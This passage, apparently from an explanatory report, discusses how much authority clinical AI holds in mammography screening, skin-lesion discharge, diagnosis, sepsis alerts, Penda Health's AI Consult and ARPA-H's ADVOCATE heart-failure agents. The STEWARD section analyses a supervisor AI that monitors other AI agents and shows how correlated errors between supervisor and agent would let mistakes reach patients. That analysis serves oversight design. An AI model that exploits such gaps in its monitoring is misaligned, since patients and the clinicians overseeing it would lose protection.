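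*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, a 2025 analysis of the full trial, covered nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and the rate of false alarms was nearly identical.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They are the best evidence of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided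 in advance to accept AI-supported reading if the trial could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that the AI procedure is not much worse than double reading on this measure, but not that it is better.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise simply because screening finds more. Multiplying the rates by the size of each group gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones the next screening round would have caught, and finding those early could help. Some may never have caused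 symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many cancers are of each kind.

The Swedish trial was also a single trial, with one AI program, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists at one reading site. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of how well AI distinguishes mammograms with cancer from those without. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average was about 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. A hospital that wants to copy the Swedish procedure should first test the software on its own patients' mammograms.

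### Mammograms that nobody reads

A procedure like MASAI's can remove at most half of the human readings, because two people normally read each mammogram and one must still do so. MASAI came close to that limit. To save more, a programme has to leave some mammograms without any human reading.

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tried this with 31,301 women, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the team compared ordinary double reading with a procedure in which mammograms that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. With this procedure, radiologists did not read about two-thirds of the mammograms, and the workload fell by 63.6%.

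The AI procedure found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 6.3. It also recalled 55 women per 1,000 instead of 48, or 7 more recalls for each additional cancer found. Both rates rose with conventional digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

The procedure found more cancers even though people read far fewer mammograms, probably because radiologists had AI support for the third of mammograms where most of the cancers were. The result therefore combines a gain from augmentation with any loss from automation, and the higher total does not show that the unread mammograms were all normal. Cancers that emerge later among women whose mammograms were unread would be better evidence. Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

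*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers applied AI to 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. With 6 such cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one missed cancer per 6,000 women screened. The AI might have made up for some of these by flagging cancers that the radiologists had overlooked. Because the study was retrospective, it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every mammogram in front of them was high-risk.

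Britain is taking a more cautious approach. *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), a trial registry entry, describes the EDITH trial, which is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and was due to start enrolling in May 2026. One group will have standard double reading, another will have AI in place of the second reader, and in the third AI will determine whether one or two people read the mammogram, much as in MASAI. At least one person will look at every mammogram, and at least two will make the final decision about cancer.

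EDITH allows at most 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women, and the Spanish procedure, with 7, would exceed that limit. The comparison is rough because the Spanish programme started from a different recall rate. But it shows that the case for leaving mammograms unread depends partly on how many false alarms a health service will accept in exchange for less reading and more detected cancers.

### Discharging patients after a skin cancer referral

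Automation has gone further in British dermatology, where software can end a patient's referral. UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care, according to the *Committee discussion* by NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, but only 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

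DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses photographs of skin lesions taken with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. When its analysis leaves several diagnoses possible, it returns the most serious one, so a lesion that could be either melanoma or a less dangerous cancer is reported as melanoma. This design deliberately accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. NICE's *The technologies* describes using DERM either as an automated tool or with a second read by a health professional. A hospital's statement that it "uses DERM" therefore does not reveal which authority mode applies.

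DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European certification for the highest-risk medical devices. NICE conditionally recommends it for three years while researchers gather more evidence on its clinical and cost-effectiveness, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The recommendation, in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), covers adults whom primary care has already referred. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

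Patients with darker skin have an additional safeguard. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that if DERM would discharge someone with one of the two darkest skin types on a standard six-type scale, the system sends the case to a clinician instead. This affects about 2–4% of patients. The software's authority therefore varies by case. It has the same task for everyone, but it may close a case only when there is strong enough evidence for patients of that skin type.

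Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM went live in October 2026 across 18 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) in South East England, where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without involving a dermatologist. Automated discharge is now in routine use, although the evidence NICE asked for is still incomplete.

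The miss rate matters more for urgent skin cancer referrals than for breast screening because cancer is about ten times as common among these patients. Of 1,000 people referred, about 60 have skin cancer. A program with 95% sensitivity would miss 3 of them, and one with 99% sensitivity would miss fewer than 1.

The same performance can sound very different depending on which figure a company reports. Suppose the program with 95% sensitivity discharges 400 of the 1,000 people. It has missed 5% of the cancers, but more than 99% of the people it discharged do not have cancer. The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because about 94% of people discharged at random would not have cancer either. Hospitals should therefore ask for the share of cancers missed, with a separate figure for melanoma, which is more likely than most skin cancers to be fatal.

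Measuring that share takes effort because patients discharged without seeing a dermatologist do not usually have a biopsy. A hospital could have dermatologists review a sample of these cases, or check cancer registries a year or two later. Otherwise, it will learn of a missed cancer only when a patient notices the lesion changing and goes back to a doctor.

### Patients with symptoms

When the woman with diabetes comes in short of breath, most of the features that favour automation are missing. The question is open-ended, because the problem could be in her heart, lungs or blood. She is clearly unwell, so "nothing wrong" is unlikely to be the right answer. There may be no single test that settles the diagnosis, and her doctor may have to start treatment before any results come back.

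Many tests of diagnostic AI use a written case in which someone has already collected the important facts. In a clinic, the information is incomplete at the start, and someone first has to notice, for example, that a patient's ankles are swollen. A program that never receives this fact may reason correctly and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

Some steps in diagnosis resemble screening. Looking for a blocked artery on a stroke scan, for example, is a narrow task, and a specialist still decides whether to operate. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that AI-supported stroke imaging at 26 NHS hospitals doubled the rate of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a blood clot from the brain, and improved patients' condition at discharge.

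The evidence is thinner for open-ended reasoning, where a clinician must turn scattered information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI-assisted diagnosis, treats such reasoning separately from visual tasks and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. However, the Digital Medicine Society reports that AI assistance in urgent care reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. This supports augmentation over working without AI, but does not show whether AI alone would have done better or worse.

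The Society also reports that models which scored 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge scored only 45–69% on clinical decisions and 40–50% on patient safety. It warns that much of the literature describes systems no longer in use, so newer models probably score higher. The gap is more informative than the scores because it shows that knowing medicine and managing a patient are different abilities.

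Augmentation is the usual choice for these patients, mainly because the doctor has information that the software lacks and can order another test, examine the patient again or wait to see what happens. But adding a doctor does not always improve the result. Suppose a program makes the right diagnosis in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews its answers, corrects 4 of the 10 errors and wrongly changes 9 of the 90 correct answers. Together they are right in 85 cases, five fewer than the program alone.

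The balance depends on how good the program is. If the doctor always catches 40% of its errors, the pair does better than the program alone only if the doctor spoils fewer than:

- about 1 in 6 correct answers, when the program is right 70% of the time
- about 1 in 22, when it is right 90% of the time
- about 1 in 250, when it is right 99% of the time

The best argument for letting AI make some diagnoses alone is that, as the software improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. But it depends on counting all errors equally, and a doctor who catches one missed heart attack may do more good than harm even if they also order several unnecessary blood tests.

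Breast screening provides some evidence of people overruling correct software. In a retrospective study of NHS mammograms, AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and other experts arbitrate if they disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included this step and found that the arbitrators overruled some of the AI's correct recalls, so patients did not get the full benefit of the AI's better detection.

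The Digital Medicine Society reports that AI assistance makes some doctors more accurate and others less so, with no reliable way to predict who will benefit. A hospital that compares AI alone with doctors using AI should therefore test its own doctors, both with and without AI.

### Separate cases or separate stages

One proposal for radiology is to have AI and radiologists share fewer decisions. They could divide the cases, with the AI reporting clearly normal scans and radiologists reading the rest. Or they could divide the work on each case. For example, the AI might collect a patient's history and earlier scans before the radiologist interprets the new one, or check for missed findings afterward.

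*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, found three ways of adding AI to double reading. AI can be a second, independent reader, it can determine how many people read each mammogram, or it can mark the image while people keep full authority over the decision. The first two separate the AI's role from the radiologist's to some extent, while in the third a radiologist has to weigh the AI's opinion while reading the image.

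Independent reading is most valuable when people and software make different mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined 95 cancers. The AI missed 8, and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. This comparison is unfair to the humans, because several of them read each case and a single miss was enough to count. Of the AI's 8 misses, 7 were masses, while the human misses included 4 areas of uneven density, a type of finding the AI never missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that human readers and the AI could catch some of each other's errors if each reads the case without the other's answer.

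Dividing cases between AI and radiologists also has drawbacks. If AI takes all the easy cases, radiologists spend the whole day on difficult ones and see fewer normal scans for comparison, which may affect their skills. Someone also has to decide which cases are easy. If the AI decides, it has the same authority as triage software when nobody reads the scans it doesn't flag.

Dividing cases between the AI and clinicians makes most sense where the AI rarely makes errors on the cases it keeps and the hospital can measure those errors. Dividing the stages of each case is safer where the AI might miss something serious, because a person still sees every patient. For a patient with unexplained symptoms, the AI could prepare the record, the doctor could examine the patient and form a first opinion independently, and the AI could then check the doctor's list of diagnoses.

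| Task | Setting | Mode | What catches an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading retinal photographs | Primary care or diabetes clinic | Automation | An eye specialist catches false alarms if the patient attends; the next yearly photograph may catch misses |
| Choosing one or two readers for a mammogram | Swedish breast screening | Automation | A radiologist reads every mammogram |
| Deciding whether to recall a woman | Swedish breast screening | Augmentation | A second reader or consensus meeting in some cases; further tests after a recall |
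| Clearing low-risk mammograms | Spanish breast screening study | Automation | Later symptoms or the next screening round |
| Discharging patients with harmless-looking skin lesions | NHS dermatology | Automation | Clinician review for darker skin types; otherwise audits or the patient's return |
| Diagnosing unexplained symptoms | Clinic or urgent care | Augmentation | The doctor's examination, further tests and the course of the illness |

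## Monitoring patients, clinicians and other AI systems

A diagnosis describes a patient at one moment, but a stable patient can become dangerously ill within hours, so hospitals run software that tracks patients after the doctor leaves. Some clinics also run software that checks clinicians' work as they do it, and the US government is funding an AI system that will monitor other AI systems. Most of these systems are meant to change decisions that are still open, so they fall outside the authority mode called "monitoring", even though people use that word for all of them.

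### Alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse and a fever, also appear in many patients who don't have it. A sepsis program uses the vital signs and blood results in the patient's record to keep updating a risk score, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. The recipient can examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or dismiss the alert. This is augmentation, because the patient's care doesn't change until a person acts.

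The best-known early product for predicting sepsis came from Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the program missed 1,709 of these cases, or two in three. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 18% of the total, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

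The sepsis program was even less useful in practice, because clinicians had already spotted many of the patients it correctly flagged. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated in time. Epic has since revised the model, so these results are weak evidence about the current product. They still show why a hospital should count how many patients an alert identifies that staff have not already spotted.

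*Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) reported more encouraging results for another program, TREWS. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom the program had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study compares quick responses with slow ones, and since every patient had an alert, it doesn't show how patients would have done without TREWS. A ward that is slow to answer alerts may also be short of staff in ways that harm patients anyway.

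Randomised trials have since given better evidence. *Real-Time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) tested a program called CONCERN across 74 hospital units and about 61,000 patient stays. In the units that used it, the risk of death was about 36% lower, while unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. Perhaps staff were moving patients early enough to help them, which would fit with the fall in deaths, but every extra transfer also takes up a bed.

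CONCERN looks for patterns in what nurses record, such as extra checks of vital signs in the middle of the night, and in effect passes their worry on to the rest of the team. It uses these patterns because nurses tend to watch a patient more closely when something seems wrong.

The software may not need to be sophisticated. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) tested a simple automated rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness in 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The trial included about 60,000 patients and found a 15% lower risk of death in hospital within 90 days with the rule. Nobody has compared the rule directly with CONCERN, but the result suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from getting someone to the bedside.

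### Why most alerts are false

Even a good program produces mostly false alerts if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose a hypothetical program flags 80% of the patients who are about to deteriorate and wrongly flags 5% of those who are not. The table shows the results per 1,000 patients as deterioration becomes rarer.

| Patients about to deteriorate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
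|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | about 50 | under 2% |

The program is equally accurate in every row. If a hospital moves it from intensive care to an ordinary ward, its alerts could go from mostly true to mostly false even though the software hasn't changed.

Repeated scoring increases the share of patients who trigger a false alert. Suppose a program scores a patient every hour, with a 0.5% chance of a false alert each time. Over a four-day stay, it would produce 96 scores. If the false alerts were independent, about 38% of the patients who never deteriorate would trigger at least one. Real scores change little from one hour to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but the false-alarm rate per score still greatly understates the rate per patient.

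Staff who see mostly false alerts learn to dismiss them. To reduce false alerts, a hospital can raise the alert threshold, but the program will then miss more patients. It can also use the program only where the event is common enough to make an alert worth a visit to the patient.

### When nobody answers

An ignored alert is hard to classify under the authority modes. When nobody reads the scans that triage software leaves unflagged, the software has decided those cases. But a sepsis program cannot start antibiotics, so when a nurse who is busy elsewhere doesn't respond to its alert, neither the program nor the nurse has decided anything about treatment. The patient stays on the plan that a doctor wrote before the blood pressure fell. In practice, nobody holds authority over the new situation, even though the hospital's documents assign it to a clinician.

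The alert log may not show whether anyone checked the patient. An acknowledgement at 14:05 could mean that a nurse went to the bedside or that a nurse closed a pop-up to reach the drug chart underneath. Time from alert to examination is therefore a much better measure of response than time to acknowledgement.

Sometimes the person who gets an alert isn't allowed to do what it calls for. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025), in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, observed 30 shifts in six intensive care units and interviewed 12 senior staff. Nurses there depended on doctors for many decisions and needed their approval before giving medication. One head of nurse education described bedside nurses who clearly saw what a patient needed but had to wait for a doctor. If an alert goes only to such a nurse, the doctor who must decide on treatment doesn't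 yet know about it.

A hospital can fix part of this by naming a second recipient. For example, the program could summon the emergency team itself if the nurse has not responded within 15 minutes. This would be a reasonable use of automation with a veto, because an unnecessary visit does the patient little harm. Whether the team can cope depends on the number of false alerts. If only 14% of alerts are true, the team would spend most of its time on patients who are fine.

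### Wards, intensive care and emergency departments

On an ordinary ward, one nurse looks after several patients and may measure each one's vital signs only every few hours. The nurse can learn something new from an alert and usually has time to walk over, look at the patient and call a doctor.

Intensive care has many more staff than a ward but much less time to respond. The units that Bienefeld and colleagues observed had 10 to 14 beds on average, with 8 to 12 nurses and 6 to 8 doctors on each morning shift, so someone is nearly always close enough to respond. But if a patient's heart rhythm becomes dangerous, a nurse with two minutes to act can't study the data first, so they act on the alarm and check afterwards whether it was right. The step is still augmentation, because the nurse could decline to act, but the software has much more influence than it would on a ward.

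In an emergency department, the program has few earlier measurements to compare with the new ones, because the patient may have arrived ten minutes ago. A doctor is often already considering sepsis. In that case, an alert either repeats the doctor's suspicion or interrupts work on another patient. Alerts are most likely to help patients in the waiting room whom no doctor has seen.

Bienefeld and colleagues propose more automation for monitoring patient data than for diagnosing or prescribing, which they would only partially automate. These levels of automation come from an earlier study of what 19 data scientists and 61 nurses and doctors considered best, so they represent informed opinion about a future system. The study did not test how accurate any alert was.

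One hoped-for benefit of automated monitoring is that nurses could leave the bedside for a while without missing a critical event. This would give the software much more authority, because with no nurse there to check, the absence of an alert would be the only evidence that the patient is well. A program like CONCERN would also have less information, because it depends on what nurses notice at the bedside and write down. The case for automated monitoring is therefore strongest where sensors measure the danger directly, as they do with heart rhythm or blood oxygen, and weaker where the first sign is that a patient looks different from the day before.

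### Checking clinicians' decisions

AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, monitors clinicians rather than patients. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat almost every kind of health problem. The network handles more than 1,000 visits a day.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works. When a clinical officer finishes typing in an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

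- Green means that the model has no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or leave alone.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to view and acknowledge it before continuing.

An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't follow correct advice. Penda's staff then made the checks automatic and spent a lot of time deciding when to run them. They first tried checking the notes as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and changing it was awkward, so the check was less likely to affect the decision.

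Penda also had to adjust what counted as red. Missing vital signs stayed red, since a clinician can hardly make a diagnosis without them. The model initially flagged gaps in the patient's history just as strictly. Those comments were fair, but acting on all of them would have required too much change in how the clinics worked, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold for them.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, with the tool switched on for about half of the clinicians. Independent physicians read the notes and rated the errors.

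| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The Digital Medicine Society's figures for AI assistance in urgent care match this study's figures for diagnosis and treatment. They probably come from this study and so are not independent evidence.

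The raters were strict, as the figures in the table show. If AI Consult prevents one treatment error in every 14 visits, and this is a 13% reduction, then more than half of the visits without it contained a treatment error. About a third contained a diagnostic error. Most of these errors can't have been very harmful, because only 4.3% of patients without AI Consult said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better. With it, 3.8% said so, and the difference was not statistically significant.

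Another difficulty is that the raters saw only the notes, not the patients. AI Consult reads the same notes and flags missing information, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping, for example when a clinician who already asked about allergies now also records the answer. Penda also ran the study with OpenAI, which supplies the model. These problems made a randomised trial measuring patient outcomes worth doing, though they don't make the results wrong.

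That trial ran in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026. It enrolled 9,691 patients, who were treated by 103 clinical officers. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no serious harm from the tool. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool improved clinical decisions and the quality of notes.

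There is fairly good evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians decide and write, but no good evidence yet that patients recover more often. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the tool prevented 16% of treatment failures, that would be about 15 patients in a group of nearly 4,700. Because the trial counted failures over 14 days, a benefit that takes longer to appear or affects very few people would also be hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with catching a child's heart problem that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the problem, and the child may need surgery. One case can't establish a benefit, but the trial was not well suited to finding cases like this.

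### Is AI Consult monitoring or augmentation?

AI Consult is a form of augmentation because its comments on a clinician's reasoning arrive while the prescription can still change. It resembles monitoring in that it comments on decisions but leaves the final choice to the clinician every time. The study measured success by how many current decisions improved, which would make no sense for a tool that did not influence those decisions.

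The red pop-up gives the software a little more authority, because the clinician must stop and read it and can't refuse. The software alone determines when to interrupt, but it has no authority over the treatment. This works well if red usually means a real problem. If it usually doesn't, Penda's clinicians will learn to acknowledge the pop-ups without heeding them, as ward nurses learn to dismiss sepsis alerts.

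Monitoring may also have changed how clinicians worked. During the study, the share of visits in which the clinician's first attempt got a red response fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors beforehand. That may be right, but clinicians may also have learned which details to record in the notes to avoid a red response. Researchers could find out by turning the tool off for a month and having someone observe the visits.

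Penda could turn AI Consult into pure monitoring by sending each clinician a weekly summary of the same comments. The comments would no longer interrupt visits, and clinicians would have to think through each case on their own. But the child with the heart problem would have gone home before the clinician saw the comment. Delaying a comment is hard to defend when the software has detected a serious error that someone can still correct, so pure monitoring is best suited to habits and minor errors.

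### Software that supervises AI

Clinical AI can go wrong after a hospital installs it. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) note that radiology tools commonly run without monitoring, so each radiologist has to guess which results to trust. They propose an "Ensembled Monitoring Model", in which several other models examine the same case. If these models disagree with the main tool, the radiologist knows to examine the case more closely. This is also augmentation, because the radiologist still makes the decision.

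A more ambitious project, ADVOCATE, gives the supervising software power to intervene. The $62.7 million programme aims to produce the first AI agent for heart care authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US federal agency that funds high-risk medical research, announced the teams in September 2026. Three teams will build agents that deal directly with patients, one will build a supervisor for those agents, and two will test everything in health systems.

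The agents will start with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, explains why the condition is attractive for automation. Doctors treat it with four classes of drugs, which they have to introduce and raise to target doses over months, checking kidney function, blood pressure and other results at each step. The drugs work well, but only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three classes. There aren't enough clinicians for all the appointments this treatment requires. But one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with kidney injury or a dangerous heart rhythm.

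ARPA-H plans to give the agent considerable authority. Its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited proposals, states that a clinician will "prescribe" the agent to a patient. The agent will then answer questions, change appointments, call in the clinical team when needed, and manage some prescriptions autonomously, including changes to existing ones.

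The three teams handle the risk differently:

- **Atman Health** uses a language model to read records and talk to patients, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decisions. The same facts should always produce the same answer, and a cardiologist can look up the rule.
- **UpDoc** also separates conversation from clinical authority. Rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect.
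- **Tempus AI** is extending Olivia, its existing health app for patients, so that it watches continuously and analyses more deeply when it detects a meaningful change.

Explicit rules make an agent much easier to audit, but they help less if the language model misinterprets what the patient says. If a patient reports being "a bit puffed on the stairs" and the model doesn't record this as breathlessness, the rule engine will use the wrong facts even if it applies the correct rule.

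### Stanford's supervisor

Stanford University is building STEWARD, a supervisor for clinical AI agents, with $14.9 million from ARPA-H. *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026) describes its three stages, each of which uses more computing power than the last. The software first compares the patient and the agent's recommendation with clinical trial data or, where there are none, with guidelines and past decisions. It then checks the information behind the recommendation, including medical history, doses and drug interactions. Finally, an auditing agent examines the reasoning in depth and gives feedback. For each claim it checks, the system is supposed to give a rationale that a person can inspect.

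The supervisor's makers want it to catch wrong answers and do not expect it to find the single right one. Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, says several doses may be acceptable for the same patient. Another leader, Akshay Chaudhari, thinks critiquing work is usually easier than creating it. But Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, told Fierce Healthcare in *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the supervisor would be the harder of the two to develop.

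A dose ten times too high is fairly easy to notice, but an agent's failure to act when it should have is much harder to spot because there is no recommendation to inspect. ARPA-H asks for a supervisor that assesses the risk of inaction as well as action, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet. The three stages raise a similar worry. If only unusual cases go on to the deeper audit, it can't catch errors in cases that the earlier, less thorough screening passed as normal.

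Speed is also a problem, because ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, and a thorough audit is likely to take much longer. Either the patient waits for the audit, or the action goes ahead and is audited afterwards.

The authority mode depends on what the supervisor does with its findings:

| What the supervisor does | What happens to the patient | Mode |
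|---|---|---|
| Sends feedback afterwards | Nothing changes for the current decision | Monitoring |
| Lets a new dose go ahead | The patient takes it without any clinician having reviewed it | Automation of the approval |
| Sends the case to a clinician | The clinician decides on the dose | Augmentation of the dose decision; automation of the choice of cases |
| Stops the agent and puts it in a safe mode | Care from the agent is interrupted or restricted | Automation |

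ARPA-H expects all of these. Its stated goal is to move past the current practice, in which clinicians approve a model's output before it affects care. The supervisor will therefore handle confirmation requests that would otherwise go to a person, which is far more than monitoring. Even stopping an agent has consequences. An agent that goes into safe mode on a Saturday night may have been about to raise a dose that the patient badly needed, so someone has to be on duty to take over.

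### How independent the supervisor is

The programme's targets give some idea of how well the agent and its supervisor might perform. By the end of the second year, an agent should make serious errors less than 3% of the time, and the supervisor should judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. It is unclear from the table of targets whether the 3% refers to actions, conversations or patients. Suppose it refers to actions, an agent takes 10,000 of them, and the supervisor correctly judges 95% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones.

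The supervisor would then stop 285 of the 300 serious errors, and 15 would reach patients. It would also stop 485 actions that were fine. Clinicians would have 770 cases to review, nearly two-thirds of them false alarms. This is much less work than reviewing all 10,000, but the sepsis problem would recur, and a tired clinician may start approving whatever the supervisor sends.

The figure of 15 also holds only if the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If a fifth of the agent's errors came from a gap in knowledge that both systems shared, the supervisor would miss all 60 of those and 12 others, and 72 would reach patients. ARPA-H requires the supervisor's developers to train their models separately from the agents, partly so that one AI does not simply agree with the other.

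However, OpenAI is a partner in Stanford's project and, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), in UpDoc's as well. Separate training on top of the same company's model might not remove errors the model already had. The obvious precaution is to use models from different companies and then measure how often the agent and supervisor make the same mistake.

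### What ADVOCATE has promised and when

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems from outside. The schedule in ARPA-H's call for proposals runs for 39 months.

| Month | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 9–11 | Evaluators test the agents and supervisor on synthetic patients |
| 12 | ARPA-H chooses which teams continue |
| 21–23 | Evaluators compare the agents with cardiologists, using human participants |
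| 24 | ARPA-H chooses again; the agent teams' FDA submissions are due by now |
| 24–39 | Health systems randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care |

The 24-month deadline runs from the award of the contracts, so the submissions to the FDA are due around September 2028. The large randomised studies come afterwards, so the FDA will not yet have their results on whether the agents keep patients alive or out of hospital. Smaller clinical studies should come earlier. ARPA-H can drop a weak agent and still have two, but Stanford is the only supervisor team, so dropping it would leave no supervisor.

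Duke University leads one of the two testing teams. Its clinical research institute, DCRI, names five large health systems that will take part: Duke Health, Ohio State, Baylor Scott & White, Ochsner and MedStar-Georgetown. Rural clinics will join them, and its team will evaluate both the supervisor and the agents. Kaiser Permanente, the other team, will start with existing records and later run a randomised trial of about 2,500 patients in up to 21 medical centres.

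The partners describe the authority of these systems differently. ARPA-H wants an autonomous member of the clinical team. Kaiser Permanente describes help with treatment decisions under "appropriate cardiologist oversight", and Ashley calls STEWARD an assistive tool that will not automate medicine. The call for proposals allows for these differences because health systems are to set their own boundaries and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, has already objected to autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight, an objection that may apply at some hospitals but not others.

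ADVOCATE has plans and targets but no clinical results so far. ARPA-H's programme page, *ADVOCATE*, listed none in early December 2026. The Kaiser Permanente trial compares usual care with an agent supervised by cardiologists, so even good results would not show whether software can supervise the agent. To test that, researchers would have to give the supervisory software known errors, including cases where the agent should have acted but didn't, and count how many it catches before a cardiologist does.

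## Treatment and follow-up at home

Automated insulin dosing is much further along than ADVOCATE's heart-failure agents, because software already changes doses for people at home and randomised trials have measured the results. There is less evidence for blood pressure, and some of the evidence on chatbots that give advice about symptoms is discouraging.

### What changes without a clinician

At home, patients do much of the work that staff do in a clinic. They supply the data, which can be misleading or incomplete if they take their blood pressure just after climbing the stairs or forget to mention a symptom. They also carry out the advice, so a correct insulin dose only helps if they inject that amount. And they may be unable to judge the advice. Someone who started insulin last week might not question a suggestion to triple the dose, though a doctor would.

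However, the usual alternative is months between appointments, when no clinician sees how the illness is progressing. Maaz, Maaz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes*, note that doctors can be years late in stepping up treatment for type 2 diabetes. They argue that AI should be compared with this intermittent care, not with an ideal specialist who is always available.

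Sending more home readings to the clinic may not help much. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians without enough time to interpret months of readings in different formats. This lack of time is the main argument for software that itself acts on the readings.

### Dose adjustment as a control loop

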